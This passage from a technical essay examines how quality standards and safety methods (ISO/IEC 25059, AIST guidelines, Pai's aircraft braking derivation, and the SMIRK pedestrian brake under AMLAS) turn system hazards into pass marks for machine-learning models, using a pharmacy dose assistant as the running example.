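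Part of the guidance on robustness is about design. ISO/IEC suggests that a system act on an output only when the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise hand over to a backup, such as a queue of cases for a person. The confidence scores must then be calibrated, which means that about 95% of the answers the model gives with 95% confidence should be right. This is the closest the specification comes to deriving a model evaluation from a system requirement. Calibration matters much more when the pharmacist sees only the low-confidence answers than when the pharmacist sees every answer, so the developer should test it in the first case.

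Testing user controllability, by contrast, needs a running system with its control functions in place. Evaluators check whether each function works, whether it still works when they inject faults, how many operations it requires, and how long it takes, including the time a customer waits for a pharmacist, which no model benchmark measures.

TS 25058 names types of model evaluation, but the developer still has to work out which ones her dose requirement calls for, what questions to ask, and what score to demand.

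### The second edition, and a planned set of measures

ISO members voted on a draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. In June 2026, the ISO/IEC catalogue entry still listed the draft as being at the close of voting. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* refers to a final draft, which is the next stage. The 2023 edition remains the published one.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is handling the same text in parallel. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024) took over the first edition without modification, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) is the European version of the new draft, with publication forecast for July 2027. (European standards can matter in law, because the EU AI Act lets companies rely on some of them to show compliance.)

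The main change is alignment with the 2023 editions of ISO/IEC 25010 and 25019. The quality model now has nine characteristics and 46 sub-characteristics: the forty from ISO/IEC 25010, the five additions from 2023, and environmental sustainability, under performance efficiency. Safety is therefore in the AI quality model for the first time, but its five sub-characteristics are the same as in ISO/IEC 25010, so the developer gets no new guidance on safety.

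Environmental sustainability is an odd fit, because the draft defines it as a state in which the ecosystem and its functions endure for present and future generations, and no test of a product can measure that. A new model of AI service quality covers the support users get and adds traceability, service adaptability and customizability. The draft also introduces terms for taking control of a system, which would help the pharmacy specify what happens when a pharmacist takes over a conversation.

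The draft cites the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 as its source for functional correctness but keeps the 2011 wording, which lacks the newer edition's reference to "intended users". The omission is unfortunate because the phrase reminds evaluators that the same model can be correct enough for pharmacists but not for their customers.

ISO/IEC has also registered a project to replace TS 25058, with "measurement" added to the title. The project is at an early stage, but according to its abstract, it will provide a set of quality measures for the models in ISO/IEC 25059. If it succeeds, evaluators will have formulas made for AI systems, which would be an improvement over general software measures. The replacement seems unlikely to include thresholds, since the draft of ISO/IEC 25023 sets none.

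### AIST's chain from the product to the training data

AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (second English edition, 2022) works from the whole system down to its parts, a realisation decomposition, whereas ISO/IEC 25059 only classifies qualities. In the guideline, quality in use belongs to the whole system. To achieve it, each component needs certain external qualities, which are what the rest of the system requires of it. A machine learning component gets these from its internal qualities, which developers can measure or manage while they build it.

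AIST published the first edition in 2020 and the fourth, in Japanese, in December 2023, according to its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* page. Japan's Cabinet Office (2025) presents the same chain in slides on AI safety and names the fourth edition as current.

The 2022 edition, which covers supervised learning, sets three external qualities for a machine learning component: safety (or risk avoidance), AI performance and fairness. An overview of the project by PMI Japan (2024) adds privacy and AI security. For a component, safety means making undesirable and probably harmful outputs less likely. AIST expects the safety of the whole system to depend in many cases on other software around the model. It agrees in substance with Crnkovic and colleagues, though they would object that safety doesn't exist at the component level.

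The guideline sorts nine internal qualities into five groups: analysis of the problem, datasets, the trained model, the surrounding software, and operation. Only two, correctness and stability, are about how the trained model behaves. AIST spreads the work this widely because it doesn't think a single number can generally capture external quality. A high test score is less convincing if nobody checked which situations the test data left out.

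Each external quality has graded levels. For safety there are seven AI safety levels (AISL), from 0 to 4, with 0.1 and 0.2 for minor risks. Levels 1 to 4 match the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which grade how dependable a safety function has to be. AIST assigns levels for harm to people as follows:

| Expected harm | A person always checks or operates the system | People can avoid the harm by monitoring it | Nobody can avoid the harm |
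|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of several people | use IEC 61508 | use IEC 61508 | use IEC 61508 |
| Death or injury of one person | use IEC 61508 | use IEC 61508 | use IEC 61508 |
| Lasting disability | AISL 1 | AISL 2 | use IEC 61508 |
| Serious injury | AISL 0.2 | AISL 1 | use IEC 61508 |
| Slight injury | AISL 0.1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 1 |
| Slight injury that people can easily avoid | AISL 0.1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 |
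| None | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

A wrong dose can kill, so the table refers the pharmacy to IEC 61508 even if a pharmacist checks every answer. For lesser risks, AIST starts the component at the level of the whole system and lowers it by one if conventional software of sufficient quality monitors and corrects the component's output. If the assistant also recommends skin creams, and a bad recommendation can cause a rash that nobody could prevent, the system is at AISL 1. With ordinary code that blocks unsuitable creams, the model needs only AISL 0.2, which is one level lower. This is a crude form of allocation, because the blocking code takes over part of the requirement.

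### One safety requirement, step by step

AIST's example of a component that recognises traffic lights from camera images shows how the chain works. The list of situations comes from AIST, but the hazard and the level below are illustrative.

1. **Quality in use.** A self-driving car must not enter a junction on a red light, in any conditions in which it may drive.
2. **Safety level.** Running a red light can kill, so the team does a functional safety analysis of the whole car. Suppose other parts of the car carry most of the burden and the recogniser gets SIL 1, which translates to AISL 1. If it got 3 or 4, AIST would expect the team to redesign the system so that less depended on the model.
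3. **External quality.** The recogniser must identify the lights correctly at all times of day and in all weather.
4. **Problem analysis.** The team lists the attributes that matter: three colours, day or night, and six kinds of weather. AISL 1 calls for Lv 3 here, the strictest of three levels of work. The team must also study earlier findings and use a method such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it.
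5. **Coverage of cases.** These attributes give 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values, such as red and fog, occurs somewhere, and 18 well-chosen combinations are enough for that. The saving grows quickly. Ten attributes with four values each make over a million combinations but only 720 pairs. At Lv 3 the team decides whether pairs are enough or whether the risk calls for triples.
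6. **Data.** Each case needs enough images with consistent labels. Rare cases cause trouble, because 100 examples of a one-in-a-million event would take 100 million images in an unbiased sample. The team therefore estimates how often each risky case occurs and plans the amount of data for it in advance. It may include more of the rare cases than a car would meet, at some cost to average performance.
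7. **Correctness of the model.** Before validation begins, the team decides on and explains its measure and criteria, for example accuracy and a threshold for it. It tests the model on separate data and on additional images, such as altered copies. Lv 3 adds tests of the whole system that concentrate on risky cases.
8. **Stability of the model.** The team adds small amounts of noise to images and records how the results change. Lv 3 also requires a formal guarantee of some level of stability for inputs outside the datasets.
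9. **Software and operation.** The team tests the model in an environment like the car's own computer, and then has to maintain its quality once the car is on the road.

Steps 7 and 8 are model evaluations, and they follow from a requirement on the car. The AIST guideline therefore passes the first half of the test for a component of this kind. It only partly passes the second half, because it requires the team to set a threshold in advance but gives neither a value nor a formula for getting from AISL 1 to, say, 99.9% of red lights. The level determines how thoroughly the team has to work and how much it has to explain. A team could choose 95% and still follow the guideline if it could defend the choice.

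Setting the threshold before validation is still very useful because it prevents the team from looking at the results first and then deciding they are good enough.

The formal guarantee in step 8 is the weakest part of the scheme. AIST described methods for certifying robustness as recent research that developers might use in future, yet it made such a guarantee compulsory from AISL 1 upwards. In practice, this would push teams working with many models towards designs that give the model a lower AISL, which may be desirable.

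Developers can find filled-in forms in AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management*, which has worked examples and assessment sheets. arc42 found this kind of help missing from the ISO standard.

### What changes with a rented language model

The chain depends on the people responsible for the product being able to inspect and shape the training data. AIST's 2022 edition also covers components that somebody else has trained. A developer can rely on earlier quality records if the new conditions of use are clearly a subset of the old ones, which is similar to Crnkovic and colleagues' rule for usage profiles. For products with a relatively low required level, she can treat the old data as a black box, analyse the new use and collect new test data. But AIST considers it difficult to manage quality sufficiently by testing samples alone, and advises getting detailed information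 about the original datasets. A pharmacy is unlikely to get that from the provider of a large language model.

AIST's *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), a separate guideline for generative AI, starts from a problem with the older guideline, which assumed that a model's developer knew the model's final purpose and set quality targets to match. The developer of a foundation model trains it for many possible uses and cannot decide the final one. The company that builds a product on the model takes no part in this training, so it can manage quality only from the tuning stage on. AIST also notes that generated text can reproduce training data, which a label or a numerical prediction cannot do.

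AIST wrote the new guideline mainly for companies that build on other people's models. It groups quality controls by component: the language model, prompts, document retrieval, links to outside tools, input and output filters, and the user interface. For choosing and further training the language model, it lists reliability, safety, privacy, fairness, performance efficiency, portability and training data quality. It assigns security and user interaction to the system as a whole. This helps the pharmacy's developer see which qualities to compare between models and which to leave until she has a product. But AIST describes quality, roughly, as how well something meets given requirements, so the pharmacy would still have to set the pass mark for dangerous doses.

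AIST doesn't cover malicious use in detail because, it argues, guidelines have no force over people with bad intentions. This argument seems weak, since the pharmacy would be following the guideline and could make its assistant harder for a poisoner to misuse. The closing chapter spends less than a page on software agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Two further documents appeared in March 2026. AIST's *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) covers models that take in images as well as text, as the pharmacy's would if customers could send photographs of their pills. According to Washinmura's *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans* (2026), the guideline grades the ability to relate images and text in four levels. A team identifies the level its system needs, then follows the measures for that level at each stage of the life cycle.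 Because these levels grade capability, they come closer than the AISL scale to describing what a model must be able to do.

AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ's *AI品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (2026) is a framework for quality agreements between companies in the AI supply chain, and includes a quality requirements sheet. The pharmacy could use such a sheet to tell its model provider which drug-name errors matter and how many it can accept, once it has worked out the number.

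## An aircraft braking system: from a safety target to a required detection rate

AIST's guideline requires a team to set a threshold for its model before validation, but gives no formula for finding one. Aircraft engineers have a better starting point because their regulators quantify acceptable risk. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from one of these numbers and derives the share of images in which a neural network has to find an airport sign. The network is part of an emergency braking system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign.

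The pharmacy's developer is stuck on this step, getting from a requirement on the whole product to a required score for the model inside it. The derivation is short enough to check by hand, and checking it shows that a network can reach the required score and still exceed the safety limit by a factor of 50.

### Targets and assurance levels in aviation

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), safety engineers in most fields generally begin by identifying hazards, estimating how likely and how serious each is, developing mitigations, and then writing safety requirements, including ones for performance and reliability. Aviation engineers start this process with a functional hazard assessment. As *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes it, they break the aircraft into subsystems, list the functions of each, and rate how severe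 each possible failure would be.

The severity rating determines a quantitative safety objective and a development assurance level. The safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of the failure, and the limit is lower for worse outcomes. A "minor" failure, which might slightly increase the crew's workload or make passengers uncomfortable, may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average. The development assurance level ranges from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. It sets how rigorously engineers have to develop and check the part, following DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

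Ordinary software gets an assurance level but no failure probability. Hardware breaks at random, so engineers can give it a failure rate. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and DO-178C responds with a stricter process for finding mistakes. This approach doesn't suit a neural network very well. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe machine-learned functions as inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements, so there is no line of code to correct when the network misses a sign. Even a carefully developed network is expected to miss some. Pai therefore gives the learned component both an assurance level and a quantitative objective, and expects regulators to require both.

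It may seem odd to speak of a neural network's failure probability. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, call machine learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, but once training is over and the network is frozen, the same image always produces the same output. The chance lies in which images the camera delivers. Pai adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

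$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network $f$ gives a wrong response to input $x$, and 0 otherwise. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar measure, the probability of misclassification per random input, and argues that a reliability assessment has to model how people will use the software. Crnkovic and colleagues call this kind of property usage-dependent.

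Aviation's rules for AI are still being developed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing a joint standard on aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG 114* lists a draft companion document with supporting information, due in June 2027. Pai's work has informed the committee. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA, the European regulator, is moving towards separate AI requirements for each domain of aviation.

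### A budget of 2 in 10,000

The braking system has a forward-facing camera. For each image, a neural network reports whether it has found a No Entry sign. Simple software confirms a sign if enough of the reports for 12 images are positive. A controller then triggers a warning to the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes itself, but Pai analyses only the warning.

The system is meant to keep aircraft from entering a taxiway in the wrong direction or rolling onto a road. Pilots should see the signs themselves, and the warning is there in case they are distracted. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) made the original hazard assessment in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They rated a lost or faulty warning as minor, so the limit is one failure in 1,000 flight hours. If no pilot were watching, the rating would presumably be worse and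 the limit lower.

The next step is a fault tree. Its top event is "the warning malfunctions", which means the warning sounds without a reason or stays silent when the crew needs it. The possible causes are the flight warning system, the controller, random hardware failures, and the learned component. Because the system has a single channel with no backup, any one of these is enough to cause a malfunction. Their probabilities roughly add up, and the engineers have to divide the total among them.

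This division allots 4 in 10,000 flights to the failure to confirm a sign. Dmitriev and colleagues assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, which halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Pai keeps these numbers for ease of comparison and notes that a different budget would change the resulting requirements but not the method.

Pai makes two changes to the tree. Fault trees conventionally have no entries for software errors, and Pai follows this convention for the controller and the warning system, but adds an entry for insufficient performance of the learned component so that part of the budget can be allocated to it. Pai also moves the silent warning from "loss of function" to "malfunction", because it can happen while every part of the system is running normally. The budget stays the same because Dmitriev and colleagues had rated both loss of function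 and malfunction as minor.

This is allocation in the full sense, but the network's share is a design choice. A team with more reliable hardware could give the network a larger part of the total and could then use a less accurate network.

### From the budget to a recall of 0.9

The number 12 comes from the time available to detect the sign. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of 30 knots covers 15.4 metres per second. It travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. The system has to work from a distance of 85 metres, so about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, remain for detection. At ten images per second, that makes 12 images. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, sets the same rate as the minimum for the camera in an earlier runway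 sign classifier.

Suppose the software confirms a sign when the network has found it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It then fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with the same probability $p$, and the misses are independent of each other, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{no confirmation}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i\, (1-p)^{12-i}$$

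With $p = 0.1$, the term for exactly 7 misses is $792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5$, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The terms for 8 to 12 misses bring the total to 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. With $p = 0.124$, the total is almost exactly 2 in 10,000. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which leaves some margin. This means the network needs a recall of at least 0.9, so it must find the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one. This is an ordinary model evaluation with a pass mark, and every number in it comes from the hazard assessment or the speed of the aircraft.

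One number doesn't, and that is the 6. Pai considers thresholds from 5 to 7 and picks 6 without deriving it. The formula gives a different limit for each threshold:

| Images with a detection needed to confirm a sign | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Chance of confirming a sign that isn't there, if the network wrongly reports one in 5% of images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.49 | 46 in 100 |
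| 5 of 12 | 0.172 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 5 in 10 million |

(Pai reads the limits for 5 and 7 off a graph, as about 0.177 and 0.087.) A threshold of one detection is best for avoiding missed signs, and with it a network could overlook the sign in nearly half of all images and still meet the safety target. But a single false detection would also trigger a warning, and crews would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The last column, which also assumes independent errors, shows the benefit of a higher threshold.

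Pai's derivation leaves out false alarms. It covers only taxiing with a sign present, and assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic as a result. The omission matters because false alarms would determine the choice of threshold, and therefore the required recall. Sammut and Zammit-Mangion, in *A Technique for Improving Conflict Alerting Performance*, regard the trade-off between false and missed alerts as the main difficulty in warning pilots of runway incursions. The TUM Institute's requirements for the earlier sign classifier include a precision of at least 95%, so at least 95 of every 100 reported signs must be real. A complete set of requirements for the braking system would need a precision figure as well as the recall, separately traced to the hazard assessment.

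Dmitriev and colleagues had already derived a miss rate of 0.19 per image for the same system, with a threshold of 5. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, while acknowledging that a binomial one is more precise. Under the binomial formula, their values lead to a failure in 4 of 10,000 cases, twice the budget. Correcting the distribution lowers the miss rate only to about 0.172, a small part of the gap between 0.19 and Pai's 0.1. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 lowers it to 0.124, and Pai's margin accounts for the rest. Two competent teams with the same hazard, budget and window can therefore require different recalls, 0.81 and 0.9, mainly because they made different design choices.

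Another of Pai's requirements is harder to defend, because its limit doesn't follow from the safety objective. It limits the share of misses within a window to 0.187, which is the mean of the binomial distribution plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. In practice this allows two misses. A network with the permitted miss rate of 0.1 would have three or more misses in 11% of windows, but the software would still confirm nearly all of those signs.

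### 26,393 test images

A test measures recall on a sample, and the true value may be lower. Pai distinguishes the two by requiring a miss rate of at most 0.1 in the test and at most 0.124 in reality. To find out how many images the test needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution:

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the number of independent samples, $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true rates, and $\delta$ is the probability that the gap is larger than $\epsilon$. Pai sets $\epsilon$ to half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, which is 0.012, and $\delta$ to 0.001. Since $\ln 2000$ is about 7.601 and $2 \times 0.012^2$ is 0.000288, the test needs 26,393 images.

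If a network's measured miss rate on such a test is exactly 0.1, its true miss rate is at most 0.112, with 99.9% confidence. At a miss rate of 0.112, the binomial formula gives about 1 failure in 10,000, which is half the allowed rate.

The figure of 26,393 images is a little less exact than it looks, because it depends on the tolerance, the value of $\delta$ and the statistical method. If the team accepted the full distance of 0.024 as its tolerance, it would need only 6,599 images. Pai chooses $\delta$ to be of the same order as the safety objective, but $\delta$ is the risk that engineers draw the wrong conclusion from a test, which has no natural connection to how often aircraft may miss signs. Pai also notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic and that a normal approximation could give more favourable numbers. With the tolerance used to get 26,393, the approximation gives about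 6,800.

A more serious difficulty is the word "independent".

### Misses that repeat

The 12 images in a window cover 1.2 seconds and show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. If the network misses the sign in one image because of low sun or a scratch in the paint, it will probably miss it in the next one too. The binomial formula treats the images as 12 independent chances to detect the sign, but when misses tend to repeat, there are effectively fewer than 12.

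How much this matters depends on the pattern of the misses. Here are five networks with the same confirmation rule of 6 in 12:

| Pattern of misses | Recall | Failure to confirm a sign | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, at 0.1 per image | 0.9 | 5 in 100,000 | a quarter |
| 1% of signs always missed, the rest at 0.091 per image | 0.9 | 1 in 100 | 50 times |
| 5% of approaches in fog, at 0.5 per image; the rest at 0.079 | 0.9 | 2 in 100 | nearly 100 times |
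| Every miss repeats across the whole window | 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 500 times |
| Always missed in the six farthest images, never in the six nearest | 0.5 | 0 | met |

The first four would get the same score in a test that counts images. Only the network with independent misses is safe enough. Of the others, the one with the 1% blind spot is probably the most realistic, since an unusual sign design or a few badly lit junctions would be enough to cause it. With a recall of 0.9, that network would stay within the budget only if its blind spot covered no more than about 15 signs in 100,000.

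The last network is artificial, but it shows that repeated misses don't always do harm. Its recall is far below the required 0.9 per image, yet it confirms every sign. So meeting that requirement is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for safety.

Stricter targets make this worse. If the target were 2 in 10 million instead of 2 in 10,000, the formula would lower the tolerable miss rate only from 0.124 to about 0.044. The network would improve about threefold while the calculated safety improved a thousandfold, and nearly all of that gain would come from assuming that errors are independent. For a more critical function, such as the AI-assisted runway alignment that Paul, Prince and colleagues assessed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, a calculation like this would be very risky without evidence on how errors cluster.

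Pai acknowledges that the condition of independence "is not met", but argues that the binomial model serves to specify the requirements, not to verify them. Engineers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated images, against all ten requirements Pai lists. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between a perfect network and one that fails consistently, and concludes that any network verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety objective.

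The distinction between specifying and verifying is reasonable, and it does protect against the blind spot. One of the ten requirements is the budget itself, that the component shall fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. A team that tests the network on whole approaches and counts unconfirmed signs will quickly discover a failure rate of 1 in 100. But this test checks the budget directly, so the team could have run it without any binomial formula. The argument about random behaviour is weaker. It doesn't hold for the per-image requirements, since three of the networks in the table satisfy them and miss the objective. Pai's claim that these requirements are the minimum doesn't follow either, since a network with a recall of 0.5 can be safe.

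The 0.9 is probably best treated as a design target, which the people training the network can also use to compare candidates before they have many recorded approaches. It shouldn't count as evidence that the system is safe.

### Counting approaches instead of images

What would real evidence cost? Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, give the smallest number of independent units, all of them free of failures, that can show a failure rate to be below a limit $\alpha$:

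$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\delta$ is again the accepted probability of error. For the braking system, with $\alpha$ at 2 in 10,000 and $\delta$ at 0.05, the team needs about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign, with no failures, to confirm that the failure rate is within $\alpha$. If the team instead uses Pai's 26,393 images from complete windows of 12, it has only about 2,200 approaches. Even if none of them fails, the team can't rule out a failure rate nearly seven times $\alpha$.

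The team could also follow Pai's condition literally and collect 26,393 independent images, which would require roughly one approach per image. With that many recorded approaches, it could check the budget directly and even allow one failure, so working through recall would not reduce the amount of data needed.

Patel and Jung also use real data to show how much the choice of unit matters. They studied networks that detect cars in laser scans of the road, and asked whether the share of false detections stays within a limit when conditions change, for example from dry weather to rain. False detections are the opposite error to missed signs, but the statistical problem is the same. Each outcome was a clear yes, a clear no or undecided. Of 240 outcomes, 168 were clear when they counted every frame as independent, but only 5 were clear when they counted each continuous recording as one unit.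 To show a limit of 1 in 100, a team needs at least 299 recordings to choose the detector's settings and 368 more to test them. The validation set of nuScenes, one of the two public datasets Patel and Jung used, has 150 recordings.

Patel and Jung's strict count is probably too cautious, since a 20-second recording contains more information than a single frame. They plan to estimate how many independent units the frames are equivalent to, which would help the braking system's designer decide whether to use the confirmation rule. If 12 images were equivalent to, say, 8 independent ones, the rule would keep much of its benefit, but if they were equivalent to 2, it would help little.

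### Robustness and drift

Pai's calculation also assumes a working, calibrated camera, no transmission errors, and pre-processing that adds nothing unwanted to the images, so it does not cover robustness. Pai suggests that robustness could be included by splitting the tolerable error of 0.124 between altered or abnormal inputs and ordinary unseen ones. If abnormal inputs used up 0.03, for example, 0.094 would remain for ordinary ones. Pai treats a fragile network as a sign of badly written requirements, because dirt, glare and other abnormal inputs belong in the description of the conditions in which the system has to work.

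That seems right in principle, and it would give a robustness test a pass mark derived from a hazard, which ISO/IEC 25059 couldn't do. But it is hard to find out how often each kind of abnormal input occurs. Dong and colleagues go further and include robustness evidence in the reliability estimate from the start. They consider an assessment without it unconvincing because learned components are so often fragile.

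The miss rate can also drift over time, because it holds only as long as the images resemble those in the test, and airports repaint signs, change their lighting and put up new buildings. Pai recommends describing the operating conditions carefully and considering how long they are likely to stay stable. A team would also have to keep measuring the miss rate after the system enters service, which is difficult because missed signs can't be counted if nobody noticed them.

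### Why the derivation works here

This derivation starts from a hazard assessment and a design, as Crnkovic and colleagues recommended for safety, and doesn't use the ISO tree. Several features of the braking system make the derivation unusually easy to follow. Regulators have already decided how often a minor failure may happen, so the engineers don't have to argue about the acceptable risk. Each image has a clear right answer. All the network's misses reach the crew through one confirmation rule, which can be written as a single formula, and the physics of taxiing fixes the length of the window. A pilot is also watching, so the target is lenient enough to test.

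If one of these is missing, part of the chain has to rest on something else. Without an official limit, for instance, engineers have to rely on expert judgement about what performance is good enough, as they did for pedestrian detection. The pharmacy has even less to start from. It set its own limit of one dangerous answer in 100,000, and its customers usually ask a question once, so the assistant doesn't have 12 attempts in which to make up for a mistake. The developer could ask the model each question several times and take the majority answer, but she would meet the same problem as the engineers, because a model that has learned a wrong dose will tend to repeat it.

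## Pedestrian detection: from a road hazard to robustness tests

Pai could start from an official limit on how often the aircraft's warning may fail. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets no such limit for SMIRK, an emergency brake that should stop a car before it hits a pedestrian. The researchers published SMIRK's requirements, images and test results, so readers can trace most of the numbers to their source and check whether the tests support them. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

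### The York method

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The team allocates system safety requirements to the component, turns them into requirements on the model, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it on data not used in training, and tests it inside the system.

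The first stage uses no machine learning terms. For example, a self-driving car's detector might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, and locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to ask less of the component if other technology or a person can catch its mistakes. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which an independent monitor is assigned the whole safety requirement and the learned component no longer counts as safety-related.

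In the second stage, the team translates this requirement into requirements a model developer can test. AMLAS always calls for two kinds. Performance requirements set measurable targets, such as placing a pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position, or detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements cover inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it. The detector might have to work in a defined range of lighting and recognise people in any pose.

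Hawkins and colleagues warn against general scores because errors differ in their consequences. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph. But the 5 pixels and the 0.93 are only illustrations, and AMLAS has no procedure for calculating such figures. The acceptable level of risk is meant to come from outside AMLAS, for example from an existing system, a standard or the people affected.

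### SMIRK's requirements

SMIRK is for country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar finds objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When this falls below 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that don't look like the training data. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the second doesn't reject it, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

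The system's one safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Missing a pedestrian is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it.

The team also used the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. They ranked functional suitability and reliability high and security low, and added interpretability and fairness, which the standard lacks. They used AMLAS because of reliability, but did not derive pass marks from the ranking. Fairness affected testing more directly, leading the team to balance the images by sex and age and to report results separately for men, women and children.

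Borg and colleagues adapted most of the model requirements from Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. The results below are for both networks together. The speed comes from tests of the whole system in the simulator, and the other results come from images that the developers had kept aside for verification:

| Requirement | Origin of the number | Result |
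|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | example in AMLAS | 94.4% |
| At most 7% misses within 50 m | earlier research | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | earlier research | 0.015% |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, at most one miss | adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues | 97.7% |
| Position correct to within 50 cm | adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues | largest error 12.8 cm |
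| At least 10 images per second | effect on braking distance | slowest image took 0.05 seconds |

### Which numbers follow from the hazard

The 4-second threshold comes closest. Borg and colleagues took it from an earlier pedestrian detection system and checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which is presumably why most of the limits apply within 80 metres. The rate of 10 images per second also has a physical justification, since a higher rate would hardly shorten the braking distance.

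The percentages are mostly judgement. The hazard analysis explains why the limit is stricter for false positives than for misses (drivers can't correct ghost braking), but not why one limit should be 70 times the other.

Borg and colleagues say they validated the 93% minimum empirically, partly through system tests. But the component they tested found about 98% of the pedestrians present. Its score was lower, at 94.4%, because the total includes images without a pedestrian. The tests therefore can't show that a component with the minimum score would be safe. AMLAS suggests simulating a system whose component only just meets the requirements, which would be more convincing. The team could make the detector miss 7% of pedestrians on purpose and count the collisions.

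The 0.1% limit on false positives is less strict than it seems, because about 96% of the images within 80 metres contain a pedestrian. A component could mistake 2.7% of the images of other objects for people and still meet the limit. One accepted image is enough to make SMIRK brake, and its camera takes 40 images in 4 seconds. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a car approaching a traffic cone would have about a two-in-three chance of braking for it. The real component did much better, but a limit per object would have protected drivers more reliably than a limit per image.

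### Two collisions in 25 drives

When engineers tested the pedestrian network alone, its false positive rate was 0.21%, which was above the limit. Adding the anomaly detector cut the rate to 0.015%, but the detector also rejected some real pedestrians, which raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

For the system tests, the team varied the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction, as well as the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. This gave 2,430 combinations, which they reduced to 25 simulated drives using pairwise coverage, which AIST's guideline also uses. SMIRK detected the pedestrian and braked at the first opportunity in all 25 drives, but the car hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian was 20 metres away and running towards the car, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian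 was 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before the impact. A more accurate network wouldn't have prevented either collision, because the car had too little time to brake.

SMIRK never braked for an object in 13 further drives, or in 13 repeats with small random changes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if all 26 drives were independent random encounters, the rate of ghost braking could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

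The component had more than one miss in 2.3% of the sequences of five images. This is within the 3% limit used in the test report but above the 1% allowed by the written requirement, so the team's conclusion that the component met every requirement isn't quite right. The breakdown by type of pedestrian shows a more serious problem.

### Making "robust" testable

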